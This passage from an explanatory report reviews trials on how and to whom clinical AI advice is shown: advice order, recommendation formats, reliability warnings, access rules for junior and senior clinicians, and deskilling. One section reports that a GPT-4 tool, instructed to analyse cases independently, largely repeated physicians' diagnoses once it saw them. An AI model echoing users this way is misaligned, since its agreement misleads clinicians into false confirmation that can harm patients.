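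Late advice may also have less effect because the clinician has stopped considering alternatives. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Time pressure is another argument for giving the model's advice first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when the recommendation came first, but the participants had no expertise in the task.

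A model can also give advice while the physician is still questioning the patient, as one did in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Advice at that stage can influence both which facts the physician collects and what she concludes from them.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, March 2026) compared the two orders directly. It follows up the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians may have had too little practice with GPT-4 to benefit from it. Everett and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that made a version of GPT-4 lead the clinician through a fixed sequence of steps.

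The participants were 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The physicians who scored the answers did not know which group each one came from.

The 43 physicians in the clinician-first group first answered using the internet and medical references but no AI. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The model gave its own analysis, followed by a synthesis of the two opinions. The synthesis listed each candidate diagnosis with a brief critique and showed whether the clinician, the model or both had proposed it. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

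The 27 physicians in the model-first group pasted in only the case and saw the model's analysis before they answered. The synthesis was optional for them.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone, with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the clinician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, has the same four averages in its results. Both abstracts give the model's score as 90%. The published article also reports a median of 89.5% for the model, which probably explains the discrepancy. Neither group of assisted physicians differed significantly from the model alone, but the model's average was the highest, so the trial doesn't show complementarity.

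The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The result was different for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary outcome, and the evidence for it is weaker than the interval suggests. According to the preprint, the researchers used a t-test, which treats every case as independent even though each physician answered three or four. They also assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one order or the other, so people in the same session may have resembled one another.

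The comparison with unaided clinicians has a weakness too, because no group worked without the model throughout. The 75% comes from the answers the clinician-first group gave before seeing the model's. Their 6.8-point improvement includes any gain from simply rechecking their answers. They may also have tried less hard at first if they expected a chance to revise.

After seeing the model's analysis, physicians in this group improved their actionable decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

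Physicians in the clinician-first group took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds versus 631), but the difference could be due to chance. The gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the clinician-first group, so excluding them may have made the two groups less comparable.

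Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the design of their tool, because the earlier trial with the same cases and scoring found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But the effect of the synthesis itself remains unknown, because nobody in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4 and the new participants had more experience with such models. Only 8% of them had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

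### When the model sees the clinician's answer

When the clinician goes first, whatever they type becomes part of a language model's input and can influence its analysis. Most X-ray models don't have this problem because they score the image without the radiologist's opinion. Everett and colleagues had instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, they compared 58 of its analyses with physicians' initial answers to the same cases.

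The model's analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%. The researchers added this analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the difference in diagnoses is very large.

A physician who finds his own diagnoses in the model's list may take them as confirmation. If the model is only repeating him, its agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change his confidence. Rewording the instruction may not solve this, because it was already explicit. The software could instead send the model only the case, store its analysis, and add the physician's answers afterwards. The physician would still commit first, and the model could not copy him.

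Fixed software could also ensure that the comparison appears. In 10% of the clinician-first cases, the model left out the synthesis.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the right combination is often uncertain. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of AI advice on this decision with 228 US critical care physicians. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another two or three options to consider, and a third one to three options to avoid.

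The advice came from a model that finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, groups them by treatment and compares the death rates. In a test on the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions. They lost this advantage in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The experiment used six complex cases because guidelines cover simpler cases well.

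Five specialists rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the model's advice. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
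| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made significantly better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, on the grounds that looser advice would leave doctors more room to reason. No form of advice was significantly better than no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

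Physicians did far better with the single recommendation than they would have done by following it. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to advice adaptation, their term for changing a recommendation instead of accepting or ignoring it. They placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. If the model recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician who gives that fluid and adds one vasopressor has moved one step away from the recommendation on the grid.

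When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without advice. The increase with poor advice was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the decrease with good advice. Physicians therefore seem to have adapted the advice more when it was poor.

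The clinicians also chose the exact treatment that the model recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. Good recommendations did not increase this rate significantly more than poor ones.

Adaptation helped in these cases because, when the advice was poor, treatments one step away from it were optimal far more often than treatments further off. If a model is wrong about both the fluid and the vasopressor, changing only one of them will not produce the best plan. Clinicians have less room to adapt a flag for a blood clot, since the scan either shows a clot or doesn't.

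The other forms of advice did not produce this pattern. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose more of the listed treatments, whether the list was good or poor. When the list of options to avoid was poor, physicians chose the listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions instead of 15.5%, so some gave up a good treatment.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation leaves physicians with more attention for the patient, and that disagreeing with it makes them think again. The direct evidence is thin. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

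Offering several options can work better than offering one when all of them are suitable. Medical Economics (2025) reports on a trial in which 402 US primary care physicians responded to common clinical scenarios. They chose an alternative treatment 62% of the time when the software offered several, and 44% when it offered one. Offering more than two alternatives brought no further improvement. The sepsis model, however, often listed treatments that the experts did not rate highest, so its longer lists gave physicians more advice to check.

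### A summary with or without a recommendation

A hospital could also leave out the recommendation and use the software only to organise information. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with simulated cases of injured children in an emergency department. Thirty-five clinicians decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. They heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had another 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

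For some cases, the clinicians had no AI support. For others, a display summarised the findings as they came in and showed which vital signs were abnormal. For a third set, the same display also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (interval 0.79 to 1.98). The two displays did not differ significantly from each other (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so we can't conclude that the recommendations made the difference.

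The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. In the cases with recommendations, clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared in 134 of 408 decisions. Among the final answers that clinicians chose while the report was still running, before any recommendation had appeared, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations, compared with 56% with no support and 55% with the summary alone. Afterwards, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one only 16 times. Some of the measured benefit therefore probably came from something other than the recommendations, possibly chance.

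Neither display slowed the clinicians down. Many had already chosen an answer, so in practice the recommendations mostly served as a check on it. Eighteen clinicians reported considering the recommendations, and twelve reported ignoring them. One emergency physician found it useful to stop and think when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was wrong.

A model-first workflow may not be possible during a resuscitation. An X-ray model can finish before the radiologist opens the image, but resuscitation software receives each finding no earlier than the team does, so a recommendation at the start would leave out most of the examination.

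### A warning beside the advice

Another way to reduce automation bias is to tell clinicians when a recommendation looks unreliable. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Unlike in the group's earlier trial, all the physicians received the same advice, so the comparison measures the effect of the warning.

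The warning showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models give ratings of 90%, 70% and 50%, the average is 70% and the light is red.

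Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score measures the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, so a higher score does not by itself show that they copied fewer of the planted errors. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

The added time is unclear, because the registered plan was a single session of about 75 minutes for everyone and the abstract does not report the time per case. A hospital would also have to run three models on every recommendation and wait for their ratings.

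The warning may work less well on errors a model makes on its own. Other models may easily recognise a serious error planted by a researcher, but language models often make the same mistakes. If all three models are confident in a wrong recommendation, the light will be orange or green, and the physician may check the case less carefully than she would with no light.

### Cautious advice about antibiotics

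Clinicians may also respond differently to different recommendations from the same tool. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* describes a randomised study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. In the study, 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals decided written cases with standard care or with advice from software on whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics.

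In most cases, clinicians made similar decisions with and without the software, and they could ignore its incorrect recommendations. But they were significantly more likely to follow it when it advised against switching. In interviews, clinicians described a culture of caution around these decisions.

CAMO-Net, the research group behind the study, argues that the findings challenge concerns about automation bias. However, a study of 42 clinicians could miss a moderate effect. Hospitals would use this software to end unnecessary intravenous treatment, but it could prolong that treatment if it changes decisions mainly when it advises waiting. So a hospital should check how often the advice not to switch is right, rather than rely on the tool's overall accuracy.

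The clinicians opened the software's explanation in only 9% of the cases where one was available, so explanations that take an extra click are unlikely to correct many misjudgements.

### Which choices have support?

People can become less willing to accept advice if they must commit to an answer first. This is the best-supported finding about the order and form of advice, and it comes from several experiments in clinical and non-clinical settings. Having clinicians answer first suits a hospital that wants an independent second reading, or whose model is often wrong when it disagrees with clinicians. It is harder to justify if clinicians already reject too much correct advice.

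The evidence for the other choices is narrower. The trial by Everett and colleagues supports the model-first order for diagnoses and next steps, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues supports the traffic light. The six sepsis cases support giving a single recommendation rather than a list of options to avoid. Only the trauma experiment compared a summary with and without recommendations, and it did not establish that the recommendations added anything. All of these studies used written or simulated cases, so none shows an effect on patients' health.

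## Should junior and senior clinicians have the same access?

A hospital can show the AI's advice to some clinicians and not to others. In the example of the 100 clot scans, the flags could help the resident find four more clots and the senior radiologist one at most, which favours giving them to juniors. But juniors may be worse at recognising a false flag, and hospitals rely on seniors to catch juniors' mistakes. A rule that improves each clinician's own reading can therefore weaken seniors' checks on juniors' work.

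### Who gains more from advice

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Seventeen of them compared how much experts and non-experts improved when using an AI model. Jackson and colleagues counted six in which non-experts gained more, two in which experts did, and nine in which the gains were similar.

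That count favours juniors only weakly. The nine studies that found similar benefits for experts and non-experts include the first GPT-4 diagnosis trial and an analysis of the chest X-ray experiment, and the average benefit in both was close to zero. Some of the nine may also have had too few participants to detect a difference. The studies also defined experts differently, some by years of practice and others by level of training.

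There are enough studies of broken bones to pool the results. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*. They found that with a model's help, the share of fractures detected rose 21 percentage points among juniors (95% confidence interval 14 to 28) and 10 points among seniors (−2 to 23). They counted doctors as senior if they were board-certified specialists or had more than five years of practice. They report the difference between the two groups as statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance.

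Three studies published in 2026 show how much the gain can vary between groups of doctors.

Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, randomly assigned 32 junior anaesthetists to plan care for 20 written cases with or without the language model DeepSeek-R1. Those with the model wrote their own plan first, then revised it after reading the model's advice.

In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 physicians the records of real stroke patients. The physicians chose a drug to dissolve the clot, a procedure to remove it, or standard drug treatment, or decided that the patient had not had a stroke caused by a clot.

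The third study, by Schramm and colleagues, appeared in *Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, 12 readers wrote descriptions of 40 difficult brain scans and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses from these descriptions, and the readers could revise their answers.

| Task and measure | Clinicians | Without the model | With the model |
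|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia plans, accuracy out of 100 | Junior anaesthetists | 61.7 | 86.0 |
| Stroke treatment, correct decisions | Junior non-specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| | Junior specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| | Senior non-specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Brain MRI, right diagnosis among the three named | Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| | Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
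| | Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The gains for the neuroradiologists and for the most expert stroke specialists (who are not in the table) could be due to chance. The groups were small, with four readers each in the brain MRI study and 12 physicians altogether in the stroke study. In the anaesthesia and brain MRI studies, the assisted doctors also had a second chance to think about each case, which may explain some of their improvement.

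None of these results shows that a model makes juniors perform as well as seniors. Sixteen senior anaesthetists scored 91.7 without the model, 5.7 points more than the assisted juniors. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 4.1 points in the juniors' favour to 15.5 points in the seniors', so the juniors may still have been a good deal worse. The model closed 94% of the gap between juniors and seniors on questions about drugs, but only 48% on questions about managing a patient's airway. Yang and colleagues suggest that airway decisions rely on intuition gained from hands-on procedures, which a text model cannot pass on.

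### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between ranks in how much the model helped in the brain MRI study is a ceiling effect, because people who are usually right have few errors left to correct. The neuroradiologists named the right diagnosis in 83.1% of cases without the model, so they could improve by at most 16.9 percentage points, while the neurology and neurosurgery residents could improve by up to 56.8. The benefits look more alike as a share of the errors each group made unaided. With the model, the neurology and neurosurgery residents made 34% fewer errors, the radiology residents 37% fewer and the neuroradiologists 26% fewer.

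Junior readers also got worse advice than senior ones, because the models received only what each reader had written. GPT-4.1 and two other models named the right diagnosis in 78.8% to 83.8% of cases when given the neuroradiologists' descriptions, but in 63.2% to 67.1% when given those of the neurology and neurosurgery residents. A hospital that gives everyone the same chatbot therefore gives its least experienced staff worse advice. A clot-detection model avoids this problem because it receives the scan directly.

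Juniors also accept more of the model's wrong advice. Yang and colleagues planted errors in the model's advice for five of the 20 anaesthesia cases, such as a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms. The juniors caught 22 of 80 errors and the seniors 73 of 80. This comparison is weak, because the seniors worked without the model and the paper doesn't explain how they came to be tested on its errors. The juniors' result is worrying even without the comparison, because the average junior missed between three and four of the five errors while scoring far higher overall than colleagues without the model.

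AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models. Here too, more expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, with odds 0.54 times those of less expert readers. For example, if a less expert reader accepted 40% of wrong suggestions, a more expert one would accept about 26%. Better-written reasoning raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 71%. In one case, the model gave a good argument for the wrong tumour, and four of five readers adopted its answer.

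Clinicians can distrust AI and still miss its errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice with the AI label as lower in quality, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. Wrong advice led to worse diagnoses under either label. According to Jackson and colleagues, the experts in this study were less likely to follow wrong advice. But expertise gives only partial protection, since even very experienced radiologists did much worse after wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

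"Senior" is also ambiguous, since it can mean many years of service or long practice at the task in question. In the stroke study, the senior non-specialists started at the same 66.7% as the junior specialists and gained slightly more. An emergency physician with 20 years of service may be a beginner at reading subtle X-rays. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for air around a collapsed lung, reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points in subtle cases.

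*Friend or Foe?* (Wang, Gao and Agarwal, 2023) separated experience with a task from seniority in the company. It studied staff who turn medical records into standard codes, after their company introduced an AI tool. Staff who had done more of this work gained more from the tool, while senior staff gained less than their junior colleagues, which the researchers attributed to lower trust in the tool. Coders are not clinicians, and the study measured productivity rather than harm to patients. But it shows that the two kinds of experience can have opposite effects, so a study that combines them may find no effect.

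### Why weak readers can appear to gain more

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that predict which radiologists benefit from AI, using readings by 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict the gain, individually or combined. Neither did unaided accuracy.

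The result for unaided accuracy contradicts a common belief, and the paper shows how a faulty analysis can produce that belief. Suppose that two radiologists each find 80 of 100 abnormalities on average. In a test without the model, one happens to find 74 and the other 86. If both then work with a model that has no effect, each can expect to find about 80. The "weaker" reader seems to have gained six and the "stronger" one to have lost six. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

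To avoid this bias, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of cases and the gain from AI assistance on another. Low accuracy was strongly linked to large gains when they used the same cases for both measurements, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

This does not undermine the brain MRI results, because Schramm and colleagues grouped readers by training rather than by test score. The two studies are also compatible, because the X-ray experiment included only radiologists, while readers in the brain MRI study ranged from neuroradiologists to doctors with no formal radiology training. Differences in expertise that large seem to predict who gains, but years of experience among qualified radiologists do not. A hospital therefore has some basis for treating a neurology resident and a neuroradiologist differently,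 but little for distinguishing between radiologists with four and twelve years' experience.

The accuracy of the advice mattered more. When the model's probability was within 20 percentage points of the reference answer, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points.

### When a junior reads and a senior checks

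All these studies measured clinicians one at a time, but in many hospitals a junior reads a scan and a senior checks it. Suppose 1,000 scans each contain one finding, and the pair misses it only if both miss it. Without a model, the junior misses 20% of the findings, or 200. The senior misses 10% of findings, whether or not the junior caught them, so the pair misses 20 of those 200, or 2.0% of all findings.

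The hospital then gives both clinicians a model that misses 8% of findings. Of the 920 findings it flags, the junior misses 5% and the senior 4%. Of the 80 it doesn't flag, the junior misses 60% and the senior 50%, because the absence of a flag reassures them. Overall, the junior now misses 94 findings (46 + 48), or 9.4%, and the senior misses about 77 (37 + 40), or 7.7%. Both have improved, so a study that tested them separately would support giving the model to both.

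They do worse as a pair. Of the 920 flagged findings, the junior misses 46, and the senior misses 4% of those 46, or about 2. Of the 80 unflagged findings, the junior misses 48, and the senior misses half of those 48, or 24. The pair therefore misses 26 findings, or 2.6%, instead of 20. The model had already missed nearly all of these, and the senior was no longer an independent check on them.

If only the junior sees the advice, he misses 94 findings and the unaided senior misses 10% of those, so the pair misses about 9 (0.9% of all findings). If only the senior sees it, the junior misses 200 and she misses 7.7% of those, so the pair misses about 15 (1.5%).

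Under a fourth rule, the junior sees the advice from the start, and the senior sees it only after recording her own reading. Suppose the senior keeps every finding she has recorded and uses the flags only to add more, so that she again misses 4% of the flagged findings and her usual 10% of the unflagged ones. The pair then misses about 7 findings (0.7%).

These results assume that two people's errors are unrelated, except through the model. In particular, they assume that the unaided senior catches 90% of the findings the model misses. But some findings are so faint that everyone misses them. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the 80 findings the model misses are also hard for people. The junior misses 60% of them and the senior 50%, whether or not they see the model's advice, while their overall unaided miss rates stay at 20% and 10%.

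| Who sees the model's advice | Pair misses, if errors are unrelated | Pair misses, if the model's misses are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Both, from the start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Junior only | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Senior only | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Junior from the start, senior after her own reading | 0.7% | 2.6% |

In the last column, giving the model to both is as good as any other rule, and giving it to nobody is the worst. The model's failure to flag a finding no longer does any harm, because the readers would have overlooked those findings anyway. Giving the model to both becomes better than giving it only to juniors once an unaided senior would miss more than about 47% of the findings that the model misses. A hospital can estimate its seniors' miss rate by collecting scans on which the model is known to have missed something, mixing them with others and having seniors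 read them without the model.

The ranking of these options also changes if the model misses fewer findings. With the other figures in the first version unchanged, giving both junior and senior clinicians access is better than giving neither access when the model misses less than 6% of findings, and better than giving only juniors access when it misses about 1.2% or less.

The example also assumes that the senior reads the scan without seeing the junior's report. In practice she often reads the report first, and if it says "no clot" she may look less carefully. If she then misses 30% of the findings the junior missed, instead of 10%, the pair's misses triple, from 2.0% to 6.0% without the model and from 0.9% to 2.8% with junior-only access. Junior-only access still leads to fewer misses than no access, but hiding the model's advice from the senior achieves much less if she gets its conclusions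 through his report.

If the hospital accepts every finding that either reader reports, it will miss fewer findings, but it will also accept both readers' false alarms. A senior who can reject the junior's findings will remove some of these false alarms, but she will sometimes reject a real clot too.

### Choosing an access rule

Giving all clinicians access to the model is the easiest rule to apply, and it suits clinicians who work alone. It is riskiest where a hospital relies on a second reader to catch the first one's errors, because both may repeat the model's errors. ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish screening study described earlier, avoided this by hiding the model's result from both radiologists until they had finished reading.

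Giving only junior clinicians access to the model provides its advice to the people it usually helps most. The advice also helps when no senior is available. For the woman with the suspected clot, the second reading comes at eight in the morning, so her care depends on the resident alone for the first six hours. In the example, he would miss 9.4% of findings with the model and 20% without it.

The main objection to equal access is that juniors let most of the planted errors through in the anaesthesia study. Requiring a senior to approve every override would not solve this, because a junior who accepts wrong advice does not override the model. The senior would have to review a sample of the cases where the junior and the model agree, or all of those where an error could do serious harm. Constant access may also affect what juniors learn, which the next section covers.

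Seniors-only access gives the advice to the people best able to reject it when it is wrong, and they may also get more useful answers from a chat model because they describe the case better. But they have less room to improve, and the best of them may perform worse with the advice. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without older detection software. With the software, the share of relatively easy cancers found by the 44 less discriminating readers was 1.6 percentage points higher, while the share of difficult cancers found by the six most discriminating readers was 14.5 points lower (interval 3.4 to 25.7). The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only six readers and 15 difficult cancers, and regression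 to the mean may have exaggerated it if the researchers ranked readers on the same readings.

Letting the senior see the advice after her own reading preserves the independent check and still lets her use the flags. This takes her more time, and people who commit to an answer first tend to accept less advice. If she ignored all the flags, the pair would miss 0.9%, the same as under the junior-only rule, and the extra time would be wasted. It would be worse if she withdrew correct findings because the AI had not flagged them. If she dropped more than about 6% of her correct findings this way, the rule would lose its advantage over junior-only access. The software could prevent this by storing her first reading and sending any withdrawn finding to a colleague.

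The junior could also read first and only add findings. If he still missed just 5% of those the model flags, the pair would miss about 0.3%, assuming their errors are unrelated. In this example, when clinicians see the advice matters more than their rank. A hospital that needs very fast decisions may still prefer to show the junior the flag at once.

These rules are largely untested. Jackson and colleagues list the factors that the 45 studies examined. The list includes expertise, explanations and the order of information, but not which clinician in a supervising pair sees the AI's advice. O'Herlihy and colleagues did not compare the Dublin hospital's pairing of trainee and radiologist with other arrangements.

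A proper test would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 2.6% from one of 0.9%, a hospital would need about 1,000 real findings under each rule. If one scan in ten contained a finding, that would mean about 10,000 scans per rule. The hospital would also need a way to identify findings that both readers missed, such as later scans or a review by outside experts. Several hospitals could share the work, with each switching between the rules monthly.

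### Will juniors admit that they used the model?

A senior can allow for the model's influence on a junior's report only if she knows about it, and juniors may have a reason not to tell her. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 276 practising clinicians to read one of three descriptions of a physician and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

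| How the physician worked | Average rating for clinical skill |
|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 5.93 |
| With generative AI to verify decisions | 4.99 |
| With generative AI as the main tool for making decisions | 3.79 |

Clinicians rated a physician almost one point lower for using AI to check a decision, and more than two points lower for relying on it as the main tool. They also gave AI some credit for helping to ensure accuracy, so they did not simply think it useless.

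The raters in the experiment knew very little about the fictional physician they rated. A supervisor who has worked with a resident for months has better evidence of his skill and may care less about his use of a model. The experiment also did not measure whether doctors hide their use of AI. But a resident whose career depends on his supervisor's assessment has more to lose from a poor impression than an established colleague does, so a rule that relies on residents to report their own use of AI is likely to produce incomplete records.

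Concealing a resident's use of the model would do the most harm when the senior clinician uses it too. Suppose the model flags nothing on a scan, and the senior then reads the resident's report, which also says there is no clot. If the resident was following the model but the senior believes he worked unaided, she will count the model's opinion twice.

Hospitals can have the software automatically record who opened the advice and when, for seniors as well as juniors, so that they do not have to rely on juniors to disclose it. This works for a tool that the hospital supplies, but not for a chatbot on a resident's own phone, and banning residents from the official tool may push them towards the chatbot. The record would also discourage residents from using the tool if supervisors held it against them. A hospital that wants juniors to use the model could make it a stated part of the routine,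 so that nobody judges a resident's ability by whether they opened it.

If the senior clinician sees the model's advice before she looks at the scan, her reading is no longer independent. The system could at first show her only that the junior had access to the model. Once she has recorded her own opinion, it could show her the model's advice and the junior's opinion before and after he saw it. She could then see whether he had corrected the model, copied it or abandoned a correct answer because of it, and discuss that with him.

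## What does working with a model do to clinical skill?

Years of reading with a model could improve or weaken a clinician's unaided ability, which the access rules in the previous section treat as fixed.

### Three effects that assisted results hide

An experienced clinician who stops practising a task may lose the ability to do it, which is called deskilling. A trainee may never gain the ability, because the model supplies answers they would otherwise have to work out. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls this upskilling inhibition and warns that trainees who rely too much on AI face fewer difficult decisions. But a learner who sees many scans alongside the model's answers may become better at reading scans without the model.

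Suppose three radiologists have used the clot model for a year, and a hospital tests each of them on 20 scans with clots.

| | Clots found alone, a year ago | Clots found alone, now | Clots found with the model, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior who has lost skill | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Resident who has learned from the model | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Resident who has learned nothing | 15 | 15 | 19 |

All three find 19 clots with the model, so the hospital's ordinary records would show no difference between them, and the hospital would have to test them without the model to see it.

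For trainees, the hospital also needs a comparison group that trains without the model. If residents in that group usually improve over a year from finding 15 clots to finding 18, a resident who goes from 15 to 16 with the model has improved, but he may have learned less than he would have without it.

### Novices who learned from a model

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025; latest version titled *Tool and Trainer?*) reports two preregistered experiments that included an unaided test. The participants were medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China, about 23 years old on average and new to reading scans. After a one-hour lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real CT scans of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They then judged 30 new scans, 15 of which showed cancer.

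In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 336 trainees to four groups of 84. One group never saw the model's output, one saw it only in the workshop, one saw it only while judging the 30 scans, and one saw it both times. The output consisted of an outline around the nodule, the probability of cancer, and seven features such as volume and location.

| | Correct answers, judging alone | Correct answers, judging with the model |
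|---|---|---|
| Workshop without the model | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with the model | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The model alone got 83.3% right, more than any group's average. The column for trainees who judged alone shows whether they learned from the model. Among these trainees, those who had seen the model in the workshop scored 3.2 percentage points higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan out of 30.

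This gain might not benefit patients. The average trainee in this group raised about 1.6 fewer false alarms than trainees who never saw the model, but missed about 0.6 more of the 15 cancers. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. If it is real, a hospital that considers a missed cancer at least three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the workshop without the model.

The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, produced a larger gain. One group used the model for the first 15 scans and then lost access to it. On the last 15 scans, this group scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had the model (difference 9.9 points, interval 6.0 to 13.8). It also found more of the cancers.

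Another group saw only the outlined nodule and the probability of cancer, and only during the workshop. It scored 82.4%, so trainees could learn something without the list of features. In their paper, He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than that of the full workshop in the first experiment, but by their figures it was larger, at 4.7 points compared with 3.2. However, the two experiments are hard to compare because the last 15 scans may have been easier than the full set of 30.

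The workshop with the model did not clearly teach trainees to recognise the model's errors. Among trainees who then judged scans with the model, those who had trained with it rejected 66% of its wrong answers, and those who had trained without it rejected 67%. Those who had trained with it also accepted more of its correct answers.

He and colleagues also report that these trainees rejected more wrong answers when the model's answer counted as "cancer" only at a probability of 95% or more. But this stricter cut-off raises the number of wrong answers from 5 to 13, because cancers that the model gave a probability of 50% to 95% now count as wrong answers. A trainee who saw "80%" for one of these cancers and answered "cancer" would count as having rejected the model's advice, although she had probably followed it.

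Learning from the same model may also give trainees the same blind spots. The researchers tested this by combining trainees' answers into hypothetical committees of three that decided by majority vote. Committees of unaided trainees who had never seen the model scored 5.1 points lower than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. The shortfall was 6.4 points for those who had seen the model in the workshop. In the second experiment, the shortfall was 5.2 points without the model and 2.6 points among trainees who had used it on the first 15 scans. A hospital that relies on double reading might prefer to let trainees use the model on practice cases, where they compare its answer with their own.

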